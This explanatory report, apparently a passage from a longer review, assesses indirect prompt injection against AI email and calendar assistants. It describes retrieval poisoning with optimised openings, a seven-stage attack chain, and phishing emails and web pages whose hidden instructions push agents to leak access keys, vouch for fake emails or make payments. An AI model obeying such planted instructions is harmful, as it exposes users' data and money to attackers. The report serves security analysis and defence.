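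sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. In the study, the software passed the five highest-scoring texts to the model, so a planted text had to score higher than all but four of the genuine ones.

The researchers tried ordinary planted instructions in 11 standard collections, covering subjects such as news, finance and science, and the search never retrieved them in response to natural questions. For example, a text about sending data to a stranger has little in common with a question about travel expenses, so genuine documents about travel expenses score higher.

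The researchers then added a short opening to the planted text to raise its score. An automated search tried many openings and gradually concentrated on those that scored best. With this addition, the retrieval system returned the planted text almost every time, across eight embedding models, for as little as $0.21 per question. In one test, a single planted email made a group of GPT-4o agents send out the keys that give access to a user's other computers. The paper gives the success rate as "over 80%" in one place and "up to 80%" in another.

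The attacker still has to guess what the user will ask, because each opening is written for a particular question. Openings for 100 questions would cost $21, at $0.21 each, so money isn't much of an obstacle. But an unusual question would probably match none of them. The attacker also needs access to the embedding model that the product uses, which the company may not offer to outsiders.

Calendars offer less protection of this kind. When a user asks, "Am I free on Saturday?", the assistant fetches events by date, and the attacker chooses the date of the invitation. A request to summarise today's email works the same way. Chang and colleagues criticise earlier tests for assuming that the hostile text is in the latest email. Their criticism is fair for searches of a large archive, but the assumption is realistic for people who use an assistant to catch up each morning.

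### Longer attacks on live products

Demonstrations such as EchoLeak and the Gemini calendar attack had to get past every step in a product that people were using. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, reviewed 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 to see how such attacks had changed. They treat prompt injection as the first of seven possible stages:

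1. getting instructions into the model's context;
2. overcoming the model's restrictions;
3. finding out what the assistant can reach;
4. remaining available for later use, for example in the assistant's memory;
5. receiving new orders from the attacker;
6. spreading to other programs or people;
7. doing the intended harm, such as stealing data.

An attack can skip stages. The earliest attacks typically gained access, overrode the model's instructions and stole something. The invitation attack on Gemini also persisted, because the invitation stayed in the calendar, and spread when one agent's output triggered another agent.

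| Period | Cases | Four or more stages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 58% |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 71% |

No case had more than five stages. In the table, 22 cases had four or more, although the paper's abstract gives "at least twenty-one".

The trend is real in that researchers now demonstrate more elaborate attacks, but three cases are little evidence for 2023. Part of the growth also comes from a change of target. Brodt and colleagues count an attack as reaching the fourth stage if its email stays in a mailbox, where the assistant may retrieve it again. They didn't count the web pages and images used in the 2023 attacks this way, so an attack can gain a stage just by moving from a web page to an inbox.

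The number of stages also doesn't measure how often attacks happen, because the collection consists of prominent cases, most of them demonstrations by researchers. Its clearest financial loss occurred in 2024, when someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over $47,000. Freysa was a public game in which people paid for the chance to try this, so the loss is weak evidence of the risk to ordinary users.

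### What criminals have put in emails

The best evidence of criminals targeting email assistants comes from Barracuda, an email-security company. On 7 October, the company described a phishing campaign aimed at both recipients and their assistants (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*).

The sample looked like internal correspondence, with the same address in the "From" and "To" fields. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge senders by reputation. It carried a password-protected attachment, which scanners have trouble looking inside, and gave the reader the password in the message. The email also contained hidden instructions that could make the assistant describe it as genuine or urgent. A user who had ignored the message might then open it on the assistant's advice.

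Barracuda didn't say how many people received these emails. Mascellino's report describes no case of an assistant obeying the instructions or of data being lost. It therefore supports only the claim that criminals have sent emails containing instructions for assistants.

The campaign also differs from most of the researchers' demonstrations because the attacker wanted the assistant to recommend an email. That requires no second service, tool call or outlet for stolen data, so closing outlets would not stop it. In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice contains hidden instructions for the assistant to add a fake priority task about changing a supplier's payment details. The assistant only has to write a misleading summary, because an employee sends the money.

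Counting emails that contain hidden text can overstate the number of attacks on AI assistants. According to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns*, Microsoft's detections of invisible characters, a known way to hide instructions from human readers, rose sharply on 9 February 2026. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'invisible' Unicode characters to sneak phishing lures into emails* puts the campaign's peak at more than 2.3 million emails a day. Microsoft examined a sample and found no instructions to an AI. The senders had put invisible characters inside words such as "funding" so that spam filters wouldn't recognise the words.

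That pattern accounted for about 96% of the messages the detector flagged. The other 4% could include real injections, but this is a good reason to read flagged messages before counting them as attacks.

Some senders target AI spam filters rather than assistants. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* describes phishing emails padded with harmless text in tiny type, including an entire romance novel, apparently to make an AI filter classify them as safe. Sublime Security, which found the emails, counted a few dozen distinct cases in one week, but its engineer said, "We did not see it work".

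### Web pages and criminal forums

Researchers can search public web pages in bulk but not private mailboxes, so the evidence from the web is broader. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) covers two searches published in April. Google searched an archive that collects two to three billion pages a month, and the security company Forcepoint looked for telltale phrases on public sites.

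Many of the instructions they found were jokes or harmless requests, such as telling an AI to write like a bird. Others tried to steal passwords for software services or delete files. Google found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but without a starting count, that could mean a few dozen new pages or many thousands. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspected organised tools.

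Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes one of Forcepoint's examples, which contained complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment. Forcepoint took this as a sign that the payload's author meant it for immediate use. The article doesn't identify anyone who paid.

Zscaler could check for victims more directly, because cryptocurrency payments are public. The attacker's wallet had received some money, but no payment matched the small fee the website demanded. The instructions were real and four models obeyed them in a sandbox, but Zscaler found no sign that a real user's agent had paid the fee.

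*Notes from Underground*, from Proofpoint, another email-security company, reports that criminal sellers on closed forums are developing and advertising tools for indirect prompt injection. The advertisements show that sellers expect to find buyers, but not that the tools work. Proofpoint also expects to see hostile calendar invitations in the coming months. If that is right, criminals are only now taking up a method that researchers demonstrated in 2025. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) also reported in August that criminals were building tools to target AI agents.

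Bitsight, a company that monitors such forums, found that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP rose by 67% on 16 forums between February and August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026). AI-related discussion as a whole rose by 45%. The 67% figure combines all three topics, so it doesn't separate criminals who want to use agents for their own hacking from those who want to hijack other people's agents. Jailbreaking was still the most popular subject.

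None of these reports shows a real victim's assistant obeying a criminal's instructions, or private data leaving a mailbox as a result.

### Why estimates differ

Security companies benefit when people are alarmed about threats. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) said that its analysts "have found attacks" with malicious prompts hidden in emails. Its example, which IDM's *Threat Spotlight* reprints, is a Copilot flaw that researchers had already reported and Microsoft had fixed. A reader could easily mistake a researcher's demonstration for a criminal attack. Barracuda's October 2026 finding is better evidence because it describes a particular email.

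Companies that sell assistants have an interest in saying the risk is low. Google called the invitation attacks "theoretical," and Microsoft said EchoLeak had affected no customers. These statements may still be true, but statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Google had little to gain by reporting more malicious web pages, and Sublime had little to gain by admitting that it hadn't seen the trick work.

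"No known exploitation" is also hard to interpret, because an attack can look like normal use. A hijacked assistant searches the mailbox with a valid token, as it does for its user, and an image requested through Bing looks like ordinary traffic. The lack of known attacks is reassuring only to the extent that an investigation was likely to notice one.

Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that criminals have used a particular flaw. If an investigation would detect such use only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to:

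(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44%

That is hardly a change. If the investigation would detect it 90% of the time, the same calculation gives about 9%. Microsoft runs Copilot's servers and may be able to search its records for a known attack, so its assurances could be closer to the 90% case. Outsiders can't tell, because Microsoft hasn't published how it investigated.

The scarcity of reported attacks is some evidence that no large campaign has taken place. Thieves usually try to use what they steal, and a large campaign would probably lead to fraud or extortion that somebody traced back to an assistant. A small, targeted theft of one executive's email might never be discovered. Criminals may also have little reason to attack assistants while ordinary phishing still works. If so, the low numbers reflect criminals' current preferences more than the strength of the defences.

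### One flaw, several severity scores

People often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10, as a neutral measure. In version 3.1, a formula calculates the score from the scorer's answers to eight questions. SearchLeak, the one-click attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how much the score depends on those answers.

Most of the questions are easy to answer, but two are harder. The attack works over the internet, the attacker needs no account, the victim has to click, and the attacker can read highly confidential data but doesn't change or disrupt anything.

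First, scorers could disagree about how complex the attack is. SearchLeak relied on the browser requesting a picture before a protection took effect. A scorer could consider the attack complex because the attacker doesn't control that timing, or simple because the browser displays every answer this way, which makes the attack easy to repeat.

The other is whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component to something under separate control. Copilot had the flaw, but the stolen email belonged to the mail service. Copilot was also allowed to read that email, so a scorer could reasonably answer either way. The formula gives these results:

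| | Damage stays within Copilot's authority | Damage reaches a separate service |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to repeat | 6.5 (medium) | 7.4 (high) |
| Depends on timing | 5.3 (medium) | 6.1 (medium) |

Two careful people could therefore publish scores more than two points apart for the same attack. Microsoft also has its own scale, which runs from low to critical, so one headline can correctly call a flaw "critical" on Microsoft's scale while another correctly calls it "medium" under CVSS.

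Under version 3.1, a one-click flaw that only exposes data can't score above 7.4. If CoSnitch's 8.8 uses that version, the scorer must have counted some further harm, such as an attacker being able to change data, which the number alone doesn't show.

CVSS has no separate metric for the chance that the model follows malicious instructions, although a scorer might account for it under attack complexity. CVSS scores, like the invitation study's risk ratings, don't measure how many people are attempting an attack, so the number of hostile messages per year remains uncertain.
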